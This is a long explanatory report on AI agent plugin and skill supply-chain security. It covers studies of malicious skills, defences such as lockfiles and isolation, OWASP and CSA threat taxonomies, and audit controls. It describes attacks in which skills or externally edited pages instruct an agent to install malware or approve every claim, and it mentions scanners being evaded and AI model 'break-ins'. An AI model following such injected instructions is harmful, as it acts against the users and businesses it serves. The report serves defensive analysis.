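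Their detector, SkillScan, first picks out candidates using a search for suspicious patterns and a set of language-based scanners. A language model then examines each candidate in full and classifies it. SkillScan flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1%. The results varied slightly across repeated runs and differently worded prompts, so the researchers estimate the true rate is between 23% and 30%.

To measure the errors, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand and found 63 vulnerable ones. SkillScan caught 52 of these, missed 11 and wrongly flagged eight others. Its precision was therefore 86.7% (52 of 60 alarms were right) and its recall 82.5% (it found 52 of 63). The two kinds of error nearly cancel out:

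26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825 ≈ 27.4%

The labels were themselves uncertain, because the two researchers initially disagreed on 34 of the 200 skills.

The study's definition of "vulnerable" matters more than these errors. It covered skills with deliberate malware, careless code or merely a dangerous pattern, such as installing a package without fixing its version. The study also reports that 5.2% of skills had severe patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent. However, it fixed the severity of each pattern in advance, and one of the severe patterns was reading stored credentials, which a legitimate skill may need to do.

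*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked specifically for malicious skills. Yi Liu is a first author of both studies, and this one collected 98,380 skills from the same two websites a month later. The researchers used a pattern search to narrow these to 4,287 suspects, which they ran in isolated containers with fake passwords and keys as bait. Of these, 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed the 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, or one in 627 of all the skills collected.

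| | Vulnerable | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Skills analysed | 31,132 | 98,380 |
| Method | Patterns and a language model | Patterns, test runs and manual review |
| Skills found | 8,126 | 157 |
| Share | 26.1% | 0.16% |

The 0.16% is a minimum. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, so they would have missed malware that waits longer to act. Even if they missed nine out of ten malicious skills, the true rate would be 1.6%, well below the 5.2% that the first study rated as likely malicious. If the shop picks skills from websites like these, it should probably worry more about badly made skills than about hostile ones. On ClawHub in February, about one skill in ten was malware, so the shop would have had to worry about both kinds there.

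OWASP credits NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector with finding vulnerabilities in 26.1% of skills and likely malicious intent in 5.2%. Both figures exactly match those of Liu, Wang and colleagues, so they almost certainly come from the same measurement and are not independent confirmation.

### How the defences compare

The shop could rely on the marketplace's review, install only from verified publishers, or keep its own list of permitted plugins. It could also store a hash of each plugin's description and require fresh consent whenever the hash changes, or run plugins in isolation. Applied to the two main cases, and to a skill that reads instructions from a web page its author can edit, these defences would do roughly the following:

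| Defence | postmark-mcp | ClawHub's fake prerequisites | Web page edited after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace review | Has to notice one extra recipient | Can catch known malware | Misses it if it doesn't read the page again |
| Verified publisher | Distinguishes the copy from Postmark's own server | Exposes imitations of known companies | No effect |
| List of permitted plugins | Works if it fixes the version | Works if the reviewer rejects the skill | No effect once the skill is on the list |
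| Hash of the description | Misses it | No effect on a first installation | Misses it |
| Isolation | Misses it | Works only if the agent runs the download | Limits the damage |

**Marketplace review** has the most evidence, much of it discouraging. OWASP reports that one pattern-matching scanner caught three of four malicious test skills but missed the one written entirely in ordinary language. *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*, a post by the software-security company Mend.io, reports that the security company Trail of Bits got past every scanner it tested, and that three of its four test skills took less than an hour to build. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that even for the best scanner that only reads files, at most 1.1% of alarms correctly identified malicious skills. Review with test runs and human checks works far better, and the websites removed all 157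 skills the researchers reported. But it requires human reviewers, and one account can upload 300 skills.

**Publisher verification** would have helped against postmark-mcp, as long as users looked for Postmark's verification mark. But knowing who a developer is is little help in predicting what he will do. The developer of postmark-mcp apparently used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. The Amazon Q case shows that a verified publisher can also lose control of its own release.

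**A list of permitted plugins** is only as reliable as the review of each plugin on it. Neither of the two skill studies tested such lists, but the shop needs only a handful of plugins, few enough for someone to read each one properly. The list should name exact versions, because an update could make an approved plugin malicious.

**Hashing the description** addresses the postage calculator case. If the developer changes the description after installation, the hash no longer matches, and the host can show the new text and ask for approval again. This would not have caught the postmark-mcp update, which Koi Security found added one line of code and changed nothing else. Hashing the whole package would have detected that change, but it also flags every other update, and users who are asked that often will soon agree without reading. If the plugin runs on its developer's server, the host can't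 hash the code at all.

**Isolation** limits what a plugin can reach, whatever its code or text contains. OpenClaw can run tools in a container, but OWASP notes that most users never change the setting this requires, and that by default the tools have full access to the computer. Microsoft advised against running OpenClaw on an ordinary personal or work computer. Isolation would have contained the malware on ClawHub when the agent installed it, but many of the instructions were for the user to paste the command into a terminal, outside any container. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which sent the stolen copies through Postmark's own service, the one connection a mail plugin must have.

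### Whether skills are dependencies without a lockfile

A lockfile records the exact version of each package a project uses, usually with a hash. Many skill installers have no real equivalent. They fetch whatever is currently in the author's repository, or record a name and version number without a hash. OWASP calls the result "update drift" and lists it among its ten risks. OpenClaw can load a changed skill while the agent is running. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that without fixed versions, a harmless skill can receive a malicious update that spreads to every platform that lists it.

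Mend.io argues in a post that nine of OWASP's ten risks are supply-chain problems that the software industry has already solved for packages. Mend.io sells tools for managing dependencies, so it has an interest in this view. "Solved" is also too strong, because LiteLLM had signing and an approved release pipeline when its October release turned out to be malicious.

A lockfile protects against malicious updates, and would have protected anyone who installed postmark-mcp before 17 September. The same technique works for a skill's instructions, since a hash covers text as well as code. But most of the malware on ClawHub was present from the first installation, so a lockfile would have kept it in place.

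The post warns that package tools don't cover the risk of a skill that tells the agent to read an outside page and follow it. Suppose the shop installs a warranty skill that sends the assistant to a page with current claim rules. The shop reviews the skill, finds the page harmless and records the skill's hash. A month later, the page's owner adds an instruction to approve every claim. The skill hasn't changed, so the hash still matches. Mend.io suggests copying such pages into the skill before the review. This works for rules that rarely change, but the shop would have to copy and review them again after every change.

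Researchers do not know how often benign skills later become malicious. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (November 2026), which reconstructs the history of skills from changes recorded on GitHub, points out that earlier research mostly treated skills as fixed. Both of Yi Liu's studies, for example, examined each skill at a single moment.

### Marketplace vetting in late 2026

ClawHub's review has improved since February but has not kept malware out. On 17 June, Manifold Security disclosed that 23 of 1,508 listings had names beginning with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/" although outsiders had published them, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) calls this scope squatting. There was no evidence of malicious code in the 23, which may be why a malware scan did not stop them. ClawHub tightened its naming rules the same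 day and removed the listings within two days. A week later, when ClawHub had been scanning every upload for more than four months, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new malicious skills, two of which stole data from Macs.

Other marketplaces do less vetting. When Liu, Chen and colleagues collected skills for their study in January, neither skills.rest nor skillsmp.com vetted its listings. In August, Mend.io wrote that marketplaces still did not share reviews or information about attackers with each other, so someone blocked on one could publish the same skill on another. OWASP had already documented the same people offering malicious skills on both ClawHub and a rival site, skills.sh.

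OWASP published version 1.0 of its list on 17 August. The June draft recommends that marketplaces require signatures, keep a public log of every change and scan both code and instructions, but no marketplace has to do so. A buyer like the kettle shop therefore still has to do much of the vetting itself. For its mail plugin, the shop has to check that the package is the one Postmark or a similar company links to from its own website, lock the plugin to one version, and occasionally compare the recipients in the mail service's log with the customers who were supposed to get an email.

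## How threat taxonomies classify the same incidents

A malicious skill from ClawHub is a plugin supplied by an outsider, so it fits two of the Cloud Security Alliance's (CSA) threat categories. Better definitions would not remove the overlap, because the three categories describe different things. *Malfunction* describes the effect on the service, which has stopped or produced something false. *Insecure supply chain* describes where a part came from, and *insecure apps/plugins* describes where in the service the problem is. One incident can fit all three categories, and the one it is filed under then depends on who classifies it.

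The choice of category affects the shop's annual incident counts and how they compare with those of another company that classifies incidents differently, but it makes little difference to the engineer who has to remove the skill.

### Five incidents under two lists

OWASP's top ten for LLM applications is the best-known alternative to the CSA's nine categories. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first and sensitive information disclosure second. Excessive agency is third, ahead of supply chain in fourth place and data and model poisoning in fifth. Unbounded consumption comes sixth and misinformation seventh, and the last three places go to hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling. Hidden context is everything the model receives that the user isn't supposed to see, such as the shop's standing instructions. Vectors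 and embeddings are the numerical representations that a document store uses to search its texts. Improper output handling means that software passes on the model's output without checking it.

The classifications below take the point of view of a company that uses the affected part, as the kettle shop might.

Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 is a malfunction under the CSA's list, because the definition includes software bugs and degraded performance. OWASP's closest entry is misinformation, but it fits only partly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines misinformation as wrong or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person, a workflow or an agent. A plausible wrong answer from a misrouted request meets this definition, but the stray Thai characters that another Anthropic bug produced do not. Azure's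 20-hour GPT-5.2 outage fits none of OWASP's ten entries.

A model may invent a package name that an attacker has registered. The false name is a malfunction, and the hostile package is a supply-chain compromise. If the CSA's list allowed only one label, supply chain would be the better choice because the package does the damage. OWASP's 2025 edition used this attack as an example of misinformation, classifying it by the error that started it.

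For LiteLLM's users, both lists put its October 2026 release under supply chain, and the CSA's definition of that category gives a compromised software library as one of its two examples. LiteLLM's own staff might instead classify the release as sensitive data disclosure or loss of governance, because the leaked master key, the token with excessive permissions and the release pipeline all belonged to LiteLLM.

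The command injection flaw in bytebot was in its file-writing tool, which is a plugin in the CSA's sense. OWASP has no plugin category, and its improper output handling category fits best because the tool put a file path from the model straight into a shell command. The command also ran with administrator rights, which is an argument for classifying the flaw as excessive agency.

The CSA's plugin definition explicitly covers "maliciously designed" plugins, so it fits a ClawHub skill with a fake prerequisite more specifically than the supply-chain definition does. In OWASP's list, the skill belongs under supply chain, and also under prompt injection if its text makes the agent install the malware.

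| Incident | CSA | OWASP 2026 | Strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Malfunction | Misinformation, in part | No OWASP entry |
| Invented package name | Supply chain | Misinformation | Malfunction (CSA), supply chain (OWASP) |
| LiteLLM, October | Supply chain | Supply chain | Sensitive data disclosure |
| bytebot flaw | Apps/plugins | Improper output handling | Excessive agency (OWASP) |
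| ClawHub skill | Apps/plugins | Supply chain | Supply chain (CSA), prompt injection (OWASP) |

Of these five incidents, only the LiteLLM attack clearly gets the same label under both lists. The five are awkward to classify, so this proportion can't be generalized to incidents overall. But invented package names and malicious skills are not unusual, and for both of them the best-fitting label in one list is the second-best in the other.

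### Separate fields instead of one label

The alternative is to record cause, component, intent and impact separately, so that nobody has to decide which of them matters most.

| Incident | Cause | Component | Intent | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Requests sent to the wrong servers | Hosted model's serving software | None | Worse answers |
| Invented package name | False model output, then a hostile registration | Software package | An attacker exploits an honest error | Hostile code on a developer's computer |
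| LiteLLM, October | Unrevoked key and a token with too much power | AI gateway | Deliberate | Stolen credentials |
| bytebot flaw | Unchecked argument | Plugin | None on the developer's part | Possible control of the container |
| ClawHub skill | Hostile author | Plugin | Deliberate | Stolen passwords and wallets |

The shop can now count plugin problems without losing count of the supply-chain ones, and it can separate attacks from accidents. The table also shows that the bytebot flaw was a vulnerability that researchers found rather than an event in which somebody lost something, a difference that a single label hides.

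Adding fields makes analysts less likely to agree on the whole record. If two analysts agree on each of the four fields 90% of the time, and agreement on one field is independent of agreement on the others, they agree on the complete record only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Analysts often don't know the intent at first, so "unknown" has to be a permitted value. But if they disagree about intent, they can still use the component field, whereas a disagreement about a single label leaves no usable classification.

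The CSA's taxonomy already contains part of this scheme, since its lists of assets and impacts can serve as the component and impact fields. It has no field for intent, and its threat categories mix causes with places and effects.

OWASP has moved some way towards separating them. According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), the new edition arranges the ten risks as a target with three rings:

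- The outer ring holds the points of entry: prompt injection, supply chain, and data and model poisoning.
- The middle ring holds whatever passes the attack on or makes it worse: excessive agency, improper output handling, hidden context exposure and vector weaknesses.
- The centre holds the harm: leaked data, exhausted resources and misinformation.

An attack on bytebot could cross all three rings if a prompt injection supplied the file path, a tool used the path without checking it, and the attacker stole data. An analyst who must pick one of the ten entries for this attack is in effect picking a ring. The rings work less well for errors without an attacker. Misinformation is in the centre, as a harm, but when a model invents a package name, the misinformation is the first step in the incident.

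Some incident collections label each entry under several taxonomies. The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* maps its entries to two OWASP lists, NIST's framework for managing AI risk and MITRE ATLAS, and supplements these with the architectural layers of another scheme. This helps people who already use one of these frameworks, but adding labels doesn't separate cause from effect in a category that mixes them.

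### Intentional failures, attacks and attackers' steps

Other taxonomies avoid much of the overlap by using a narrower criterion. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which Microsoft published in 2019 with researchers at Harvard, first divides failures by intent. A failure is intentional if an adversary is trying to subvert the system, and unintentional if the system produces a result that is formally correct but completely unsafe, as when a model finds a harmful shortcut to the goal its designers set.

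The LiteLLM attack and the ClawHub skill are plainly intentional. The routing error is harder to classify. Nobody intended it, but a request sent to the wrong server isn't a "formally correct" result either. Microsoft's unintentional failures are mostly ways a model's learned behaviour goes wrong, such as when it receives inputs unlike its training data, so a broken load balancer fits poorly among them. The invented package name begins as an unintentional failure and becomes an intentional one when an attacker registers it, so an analyst needs two entries to record the change.

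NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (current edition March 2025) leaves out accidents. It sorts attacks by the attacker's objective, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which the attack takes place. The objectives are to make the system unavailable, to corrupt its results, to extract private information or, with generative models, to get around restrictions on their use. Anthropic's three serving bugs were accidents, so they rightly fall outside this scheme. Burke and colleagues drew heavily on an earlier NIST taxonomy of attacks for the CSA's definitions, then added malfunctions and breaches of governance. This partly explains why the CSA's list includes malfunction, which needs no attacker, among categories that are mostly attacks.

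MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes an attack as a sequence of steps. It lists tactics, meaning what an attacker wants to achieve at a given point, and the techniques for achieving it. The sequence for the October LiteLLM incident would include obtaining credentials, compromising the supply chain and transferring the stolen data out. For invented package names, ATLAS has one technique for discovering what a model makes up and another for publishing something under that name, and an analyst can record both.

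ATLAS records an attack in the most detail, but its records also take the most knowledge to write. On 21 October the shop could have chosen "supply chain" within minutes. LiteLLM itself needed two days to establish how the attacker had got in, and its first account was partly wrong. The deletion of PocketOS's database was an accident, so there are no attacker's steps to record. A company that wants one catalogue for both attacks and accidents therefore also needs something like the CSA's list, despite its faults.

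### OWASP's categories from 2023 to 2026

OWASP's list has changed so much in three years that the history of a category can be hard to follow. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates a draft to May 2023, version 1.1 to October 2023 and the 2025 edition to November 2024. The 2026 edition followed in August 2026. These are the ranks of the entries closest to the CSA's three categories:

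| Entry | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | – | – |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Overreliance, later misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Denial of service, later unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Plugin problems moved to other entries in the list between 2023 and 2025, though plugins did not become safer. Many now fall under excessive agency, which Infosecurity Magazine attributes to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. A plugin can introduce all three. An unchecked argument now counts as improper output handling, and a hostile plugin as a supply-chain problem. This classifies each flaw closer to its cause, but readers cannot use the list to total the harm done by plugins, as they still can with the CSA's category.

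The change from overreliance to misinformation shifted the category's focus from people to output. Overreliance meant that a user trusted the model too much. That describes a customer who believes an invented guarantee, but it fits much less well when an application issues a refund based on a false "return received", because no person relied on anything. Strategize Your Career's *AI Security* counts misinformation as entirely new in 2025, though little beyond the name is new.

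Entry numbers are even less reliable than names. LLM07 meant insecure plugin design in 2023, leaked system prompts in 2025 and misinformation in 2026, so an old incident report that gives only "LLM07" could refer to any of them. The editions also overlapped. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found that on 12 August OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 edition and stated that there was no newer one, although the new document was already available elsewhere on the site. Two analysts could therefore have used different editions as the current list that week.

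The 2026 edition covers the model only as a component inside an application. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), once the model becomes an actor, with tools, memory that lasts between sessions and downstream consequences, the risk moves to OWASP's separate Agentic Top 10. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* dates the first edition of that list to 9 December 2025. The risks on the list include hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and poisoned memory.

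The kettle shop's assistant includes models on both sides of the boundary between components and actors. The small local model that labels messages is a component. The hosted model, which can request a refund, has tools and its actions have consequences, but it may have no memory between sessions, so it meets two of the three criteria for an actor. Excessive agency is still third on the list for components, although it is almost entirely about what a model can do with its tools. Invicti reports that the entry refers readers to the agentic list. The deletion at PocketOS could therefore appear on either list or both, and adding the two lists' incidents together will count some of them twice.

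To call an agent's power "excessive", an analyst also has to judge how much power the task needed, which most other labels don't require. This is easy when a token for managing web domains can delete a database, but harder when an agent's job is to repair a system. People also disagree about how much agency agents should have. Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize, quoted by ReversingLabs, argues that agents need more agency to find and close their own security gaps. He would presumably apply the label to fewer incidents than someone who wants a human to approve every change.

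### The vote and the incident record

Until 2026, OWASP ranked its entries only by practitioners' judgement. For the new edition, it also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. According to ReversingLabs, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) processed the records, and 6,639 had enough detail to categorize. The other 1,075, about 14%, did not affect the ranking.

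The vote counts for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter. Help Net Security reports that OWASP's project leaders chose these weights so that "one noisy year of data" could not overturn the judgement of practitioners. The incidents can still move an entry when the two sources differ widely.

The practitioners' vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh place. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. The vote and the incident record largely matched on excessive agency.

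The effect of the weights depends on what OWASP multiplied by them. Suppose it averaged ranks, with prompt injection first in the vote and eleventh in the record. Invicti reports that vote and record fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, so suppose this entry was second in both:

Prompt injection: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Sensitive information disclosure: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.0

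A lower figure means a higher place, so disclosure would have overtaken prompt injection. It didn't, which suggests that OWASP combined something finer than ranks, such as points. With points, a big lead in the vote can make up for an almost empty incident record. For example, if prompt injection had 100 points in the vote and 5 in the record, and disclosure had 80 and 50, the totals would be 76.25 and 72.5, and prompt injection would stay ahead. Prompt injection therefore owes its top place almost entirely to how strongly practitioners feel about it.

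Supply chain fell from third to fourth because excessive agency climbed past it, which does not mean that there were fewer supply chain attacks. The ranking was also published more than two months before the October attack on LiteLLM. The scope of the supply chain entry is unclear. SC Media reports that it includes poisoned third-party models and training data, but data and model poisoning has its own entry directly below. A backdoored model from a public hub fits both. If analysts split such cases evenly between the two, each entry looks smaller than it would with a clear rule.

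### Why a category can have few recorded incidents

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injections to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. Invicti gives this as the main reason the prompt injection entry keeps its place.

The explanation is plausible. If attackers make 10,000 attempts of one kind and 1% succeed, and 200 attempts of another kind and half succeed, each kind produces 100 incidents. The equal counts would not show that attackers try the first kind far more often, or that it would do far more damage if the defences failed.

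But the argument that defences keep the count low could be made about any risk with few reported incidents, including one that really is small. Testing it would require figures for attempts as well as successes, or a comparison between companies with strong and weak defences. If the argument is right, companies with weak defences should report many more injections. Steve Wilson, the founder of the OWASP project, says in ReversingLabs' article that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. This seems to conflict with the argument, but they can both be true if the protection comes mainly from the software around the model, such as limits on refunds. In that case, many injections succeed against the model but do no harm, and whether they count as incidents depends on how "incident" is defined.

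There are at least three other possible reasons for the low count. Injections are hard to detect because their effects can look like ordinary hallucinations. Companies have little reason to disclose attacks that nobody else has noticed. And an injection that leaks customer data may be recorded only as sensitive information disclosure, which leaves the cause out of the record. The low count would then result from the overlap between categories, not from effective defences.

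Reporting bias can also inflate counts. False output is easy for users and journalists to notice, and it embarrasses well-known companies, so a database built on public reports will probably contain a lot of it. OWASP treats the low count for injection as misleading and the high count for misinformation as a warning. Both interpretations may be right, but the incident data alone can't establish either.

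Vulnerability databases add another distortion because they record flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. Sun and colleagues' scan of MCP servers had produced 67 vulnerability identifiers by the time of publication. One research team can thus add dozens of plugin records in a year when attackers did nothing new. Conversely, real break-ins can go unnoticed, as those by Anthropic's models did at first.

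It is also unclear what counts as one incident. OWASP attributes 1,184 malicious skills from 12 accounts to the ClawHavoc campaign, which an analyst could record as one incident, 12 or 1,184. The last figure is equal to 18% of all the incidents that OWASP's classifiers sorted, enough by itself to raise the supply chain total substantially. By contrast, the October attack on LiteLLM, with about 49,000 downloads, is probably recorded as a single incident.

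Classifiers also make mistakes, which matter most for rare categories. Suppose 5% of the 6,639 incidents, or 332, truly belong to one category. A classifier that recognises 85% of them and wrongly adds 3% of the others would assign 282 + 189 = 471 incidents to that category, which is 42% too many. ReversingLabs' account includes no error rate for OWASP's classifiers, so it is hard to say how reliably the record separates neighbouring ranks.

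### Measuring agreement between analysts

Whether a taxonomy sorts incidents reliably is something people can test. Two analysts label the same incidents without talking to each other, and someone compares the results. The plain percentage of matches flatters a taxonomy, because two people who label at random will also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

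Suppose two employees of the shop each label 100 incidents with the CSA's three categories. One chooses supply chain 50 times, plugins 30 times and malfunction 20 times. The other chooses them 60, 20 and 20 times. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, they would both say "supply chain" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of cases, "plugins" in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% and "malfunction" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 40%. If they actually agree on 70 incidents:

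κ = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5

A kappa of 0.5 means that raters achieved half of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values between 0.41 and 0.60 count as moderate. Moderate agreement may be good enough for discussing trends, but a company that assigns incidents to teams by category would send many to the wrong team.

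The study of skills by Liu, Wang and colleagues offers a rough comparison. Its two human reviewers initially agreed on 83% of their 200 skills. If each had marked about 63 skills as vulnerable, the number in the final labels, chance agreement would be 57% and kappa about 0.61. The reviewers chose between only two answers and could read each skill in full. Classifying another organization's outage from a press report, using nine overlapping categories, should be considerably harder.

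The same formula also applies to a program's verdicts. SkillScan's verdicts matched the final labels on 181 of the 200 skills, which gives a kappa of about 0.78. Checking a few hundred of OWASP's 6,639 incidents this way would take little work compared with collecting them.

Kappa is imprecise when it is calculated from few incidents. With 50 incidents, a measured kappa of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.7. With 200, the range narrows to about 0.4 to 0.6. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly all incidents belong to one category. If two analysts each label 95% of incidents as supply chain and agree on 92%, kappa is only 0.16, because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right. Two analysts who both file every malicious skill under plugins agree perfectly, even if filing them under supply chain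 would serve their company better.

A written rule for overlaps would probably raise agreement more than better definitions. The CSA's users could always label the component that did the damage and record the error that let it in as a second entry. Separate fields make it easier to see what needs fixing, because each field gets its own kappa. If two analysts reach 0.9 for the component and 0.4 for intent, their organization can trust its count of plugin incidents while it works on a clearer definition of intent.

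## From threat category to control and responsible party

If the kettle shop's employees agree that an incident belongs under insecure apps/plugins, they still don't know what to do about it, or whether the shop, the plugin's developer or the cloud company has to do it. The CSA designed its AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a spreadsheet of controls, to answer both questions. Each control is a short statement of something an organisation should do.

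### Markings and parties

Every control has five markings, which show its type, the party or parties that own it, the layer of the system, the stage of the service's life and the threat category. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, an independent look at version 1.0, explains that some types of control apply to both cloud services and AI, while others apply only to AI.

The shop can therefore start with a category, keep only the controls for its own role, and narrow the list to the stage it is working on. The Cloud Security Alliance defines five parties:

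| Party | What it does | In the kettle shop's service |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes models | The company behind the hosted model, and whoever trained the small one |
| Orchestrated service provider | Supplies platforms and layers that integrate models and govern their use | Arguably the gateway project |
| Application provider | Builds products for end users on top of models | The shop |
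| AI customer | Uses AI services, platforms or applications | The shop again |
| Cloud service provider | Supplies the underlying infrastructure | The company that rents out the servers |

The shop has two roles because it builds the assistant for its customers and also buys access to someone else's model. In the second role, it is a customer itself. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, a customer's policies should cover whether its providers' attestations meet its own requirements, as well as the entire supply chain, including the companies those providers rely on.

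### What changed in version 1.1

Version 1.1 of the AICM, from 2026, has 247 control objectives, four more than version 1.0. They are grouped by subject, such as logging or human resources, into 18 domains. The assessment questionnaire now has 320 questions. Bregkou writes that the update also refined the wording of controls to match the latest edition of the CSA's older matrix for cloud services, which the AICM includes in full.

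Half of the increase comes from logging and incident management, which each gained one control. In Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, the logging controls end at LOG-15 and the incident management controls at SEF-09. In version 1.1 they end at LOG-16 and SEF-10.

Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* wrongly lists "a new Model Security domain" among the changes in version 1.1. Bregkou states that version 1.0 introduced the domain, and Open Security Architecture's list already includes all 13 of its controls, MDS-01 to MDS-13. The mistake is understandable, because Bregkou's post calls the domain "entirely new" when comparing the AICM with the cloud matrix.

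### One control for each category

The selection below is based on the wording of the controls. A control can plausibly fit more than one category, so the shop should compare the selection with the threat markings in the spreadsheet before relying on it.

| Category | Control | Who has to act | Evidence the shop could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | MDS-11, Model Failure | The model company for the hosted model, the shop for the small one | Records of tests in which the backup took over |
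| Supply chain | MDS-13, Secure Model Format | The small model's publisher, and the shop when it loads the file | A list of model files and formats, and a test in which the loader rejects a pickle file |
| Apps/plugins | AIS-13, AI Sandboxing | The shop | A list of plugins, their isolation settings and the results of attempts to break out |

**MDS-11** requires a risk-based evaluation of how the model and the infrastructure that serves it could fail, followed by measures against those failures. The shop runs the inference server for its small model, so it has to carry out the evaluation and measures for that part itself. It can't do this for the hosted model, but it can ask the model company for the results.

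The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) give auditors seven steps for this control. Six concern redundancy or backups, such as whether several versions of a model are available. These six suit an outage like the one that stopped GPT-5.2 on Azure. They would have done little about the three Claude bugs of 2025, because a provider can have spare servers and still send requests to the wrong ones.

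A neighbouring control, MDS-10, comes closer by requiring continuous monitoring for sudden shifts in a model's performance. An auditor checks that the provider has set baselines, thresholds and alerts. But the guidelines let the provider choose the threshold and leave the auditor to judge it, so a provider could pass with a threshold of two percentage points, which would not detect a 0.4-point drop.

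**MDS-13** requires providers to adopt secure formats and processes for saving and loading models "where applicable". For the shop, this mainly means choosing safetensors over pickle for its small model. The control also covers processes such as conversion between formats, which the guidelines identify as a critical risk. The Ollama flaw occurred in such a conversion, so a company that had switched to data-only files could have met the format requirement and still leaked its keys.

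In the same domain, MDS-02 requires scans of model files at every handover, and MDS-09 requires a signature check whenever a model changes hands or the software loads it from storage. STA-09, which Bregkou describes as a service bill of materials, covers the list of components. An assessor could test that list by naming a package, such as LiteLLM 1.107.0, and timing how long the organization takes to find every machine that has it.

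**AIS-13** requires isolated environments for AI tools and plugins, so that a compromised plugin can't easily reach critical systems or spread to others. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) apply the control's shared guidance to all four kinds of provider but generally exclude the AI customer. If the shop had bought a finished assistant from another company, isolating the plugins would have been that company's responsibility.

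The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* describe the assessor's work on this control in unusual detail:

1. The assessor interviews the people responsible and reads the isolation policy.
2. She obtains a complete list of plugins and compares it with other records, such as architecture diagrams and partnership agreements, to find any that the shop left out.
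3. She sorts the plugins by risk, considering what data and privileges each one has.
4. She picks a sample and checks the actual settings, including network access, file access, time limits and whether the plugin can read secrets.
5. She reviews the results of security tests, the monitoring of plugins in use, and the procedure for shutting down a compromised one.

The shop has only two plugins, so the assessor can examine both instead of sampling. The second step may be the most valuable for larger companies, because they can't isolate plugins they don't know about.

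To keep the refund plugin from paying the wrong customer, the shop needs AIS-11, which requires security boundaries for agents. Isolation would not prevent this error, because the plugin is meant to pay customers. For AIS-11, the assessor requests a list of what each agent may do and which interfaces it may call, then checks that software enforces those limits. She also checks whether a person has to confirm actions in sensitive areas. A company that picks only one control per category will leave failures like the wrong payment uncovered.

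### Responsibility between two parties

The matrix handles shared duties through the CSA's Shared Security Responsibility Model. Under control STA-05, each provider must sort all the controls by owner, including those it inherits from a supplier. A full table for five parties and 247 controls has 1,235 cells, and one wrong cell can lead two companies to each believe the other is implementing a control.

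The guidelines themselves contain an example of this problem. In the document for model providers, the auditing steps for MDS-13 begin with a statement that they focus on the orchestrated service provider's responsibility, so a model provider can't find its own duty there. This is probably an editing error, but it matters because secure formats depend most on the party that creates the file.

Some suppliers also don't fit any of the five definitions well. The gateway project writes orchestration software, but the shop installs and runs it, so neither is clearly the provider of an orchestrated service. The project has to secure its release pipeline, because nobody else can. The shop has to protect the keys on its own server and choose which version to install. If each assumes the other is the provider, nobody may check the build records of new releases.

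A public model hub distributes models without training them. The outside developer of the mail plugin supplies neither a platform nor a finished product. The CSA's 2024 taxonomy lists plugins among orchestrated services, which would make this developer an orchestrated service provider, though he may not know it. The matrix binds only those who have agreed to it, and open-source licences usually exclude warranties. The shop therefore has to do these suppliers' checks itself, pay someone to do them, or use a different component.

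### What an assessment can show

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ)* has 320 questions and a section for justifying answers and providing evidence. Companies can submit their answers to the CSA's public registry and reach Level 1 of its programme, STAR for AI. Level 2 requires a third-party audit. A careful Level 1 submission explains and supports its answers, but the company still selects the evidence. If it answers "yes" 300 times and is honestly mistaken in 5% of those answers, 15 of the declared safeguards are missing or don't work.

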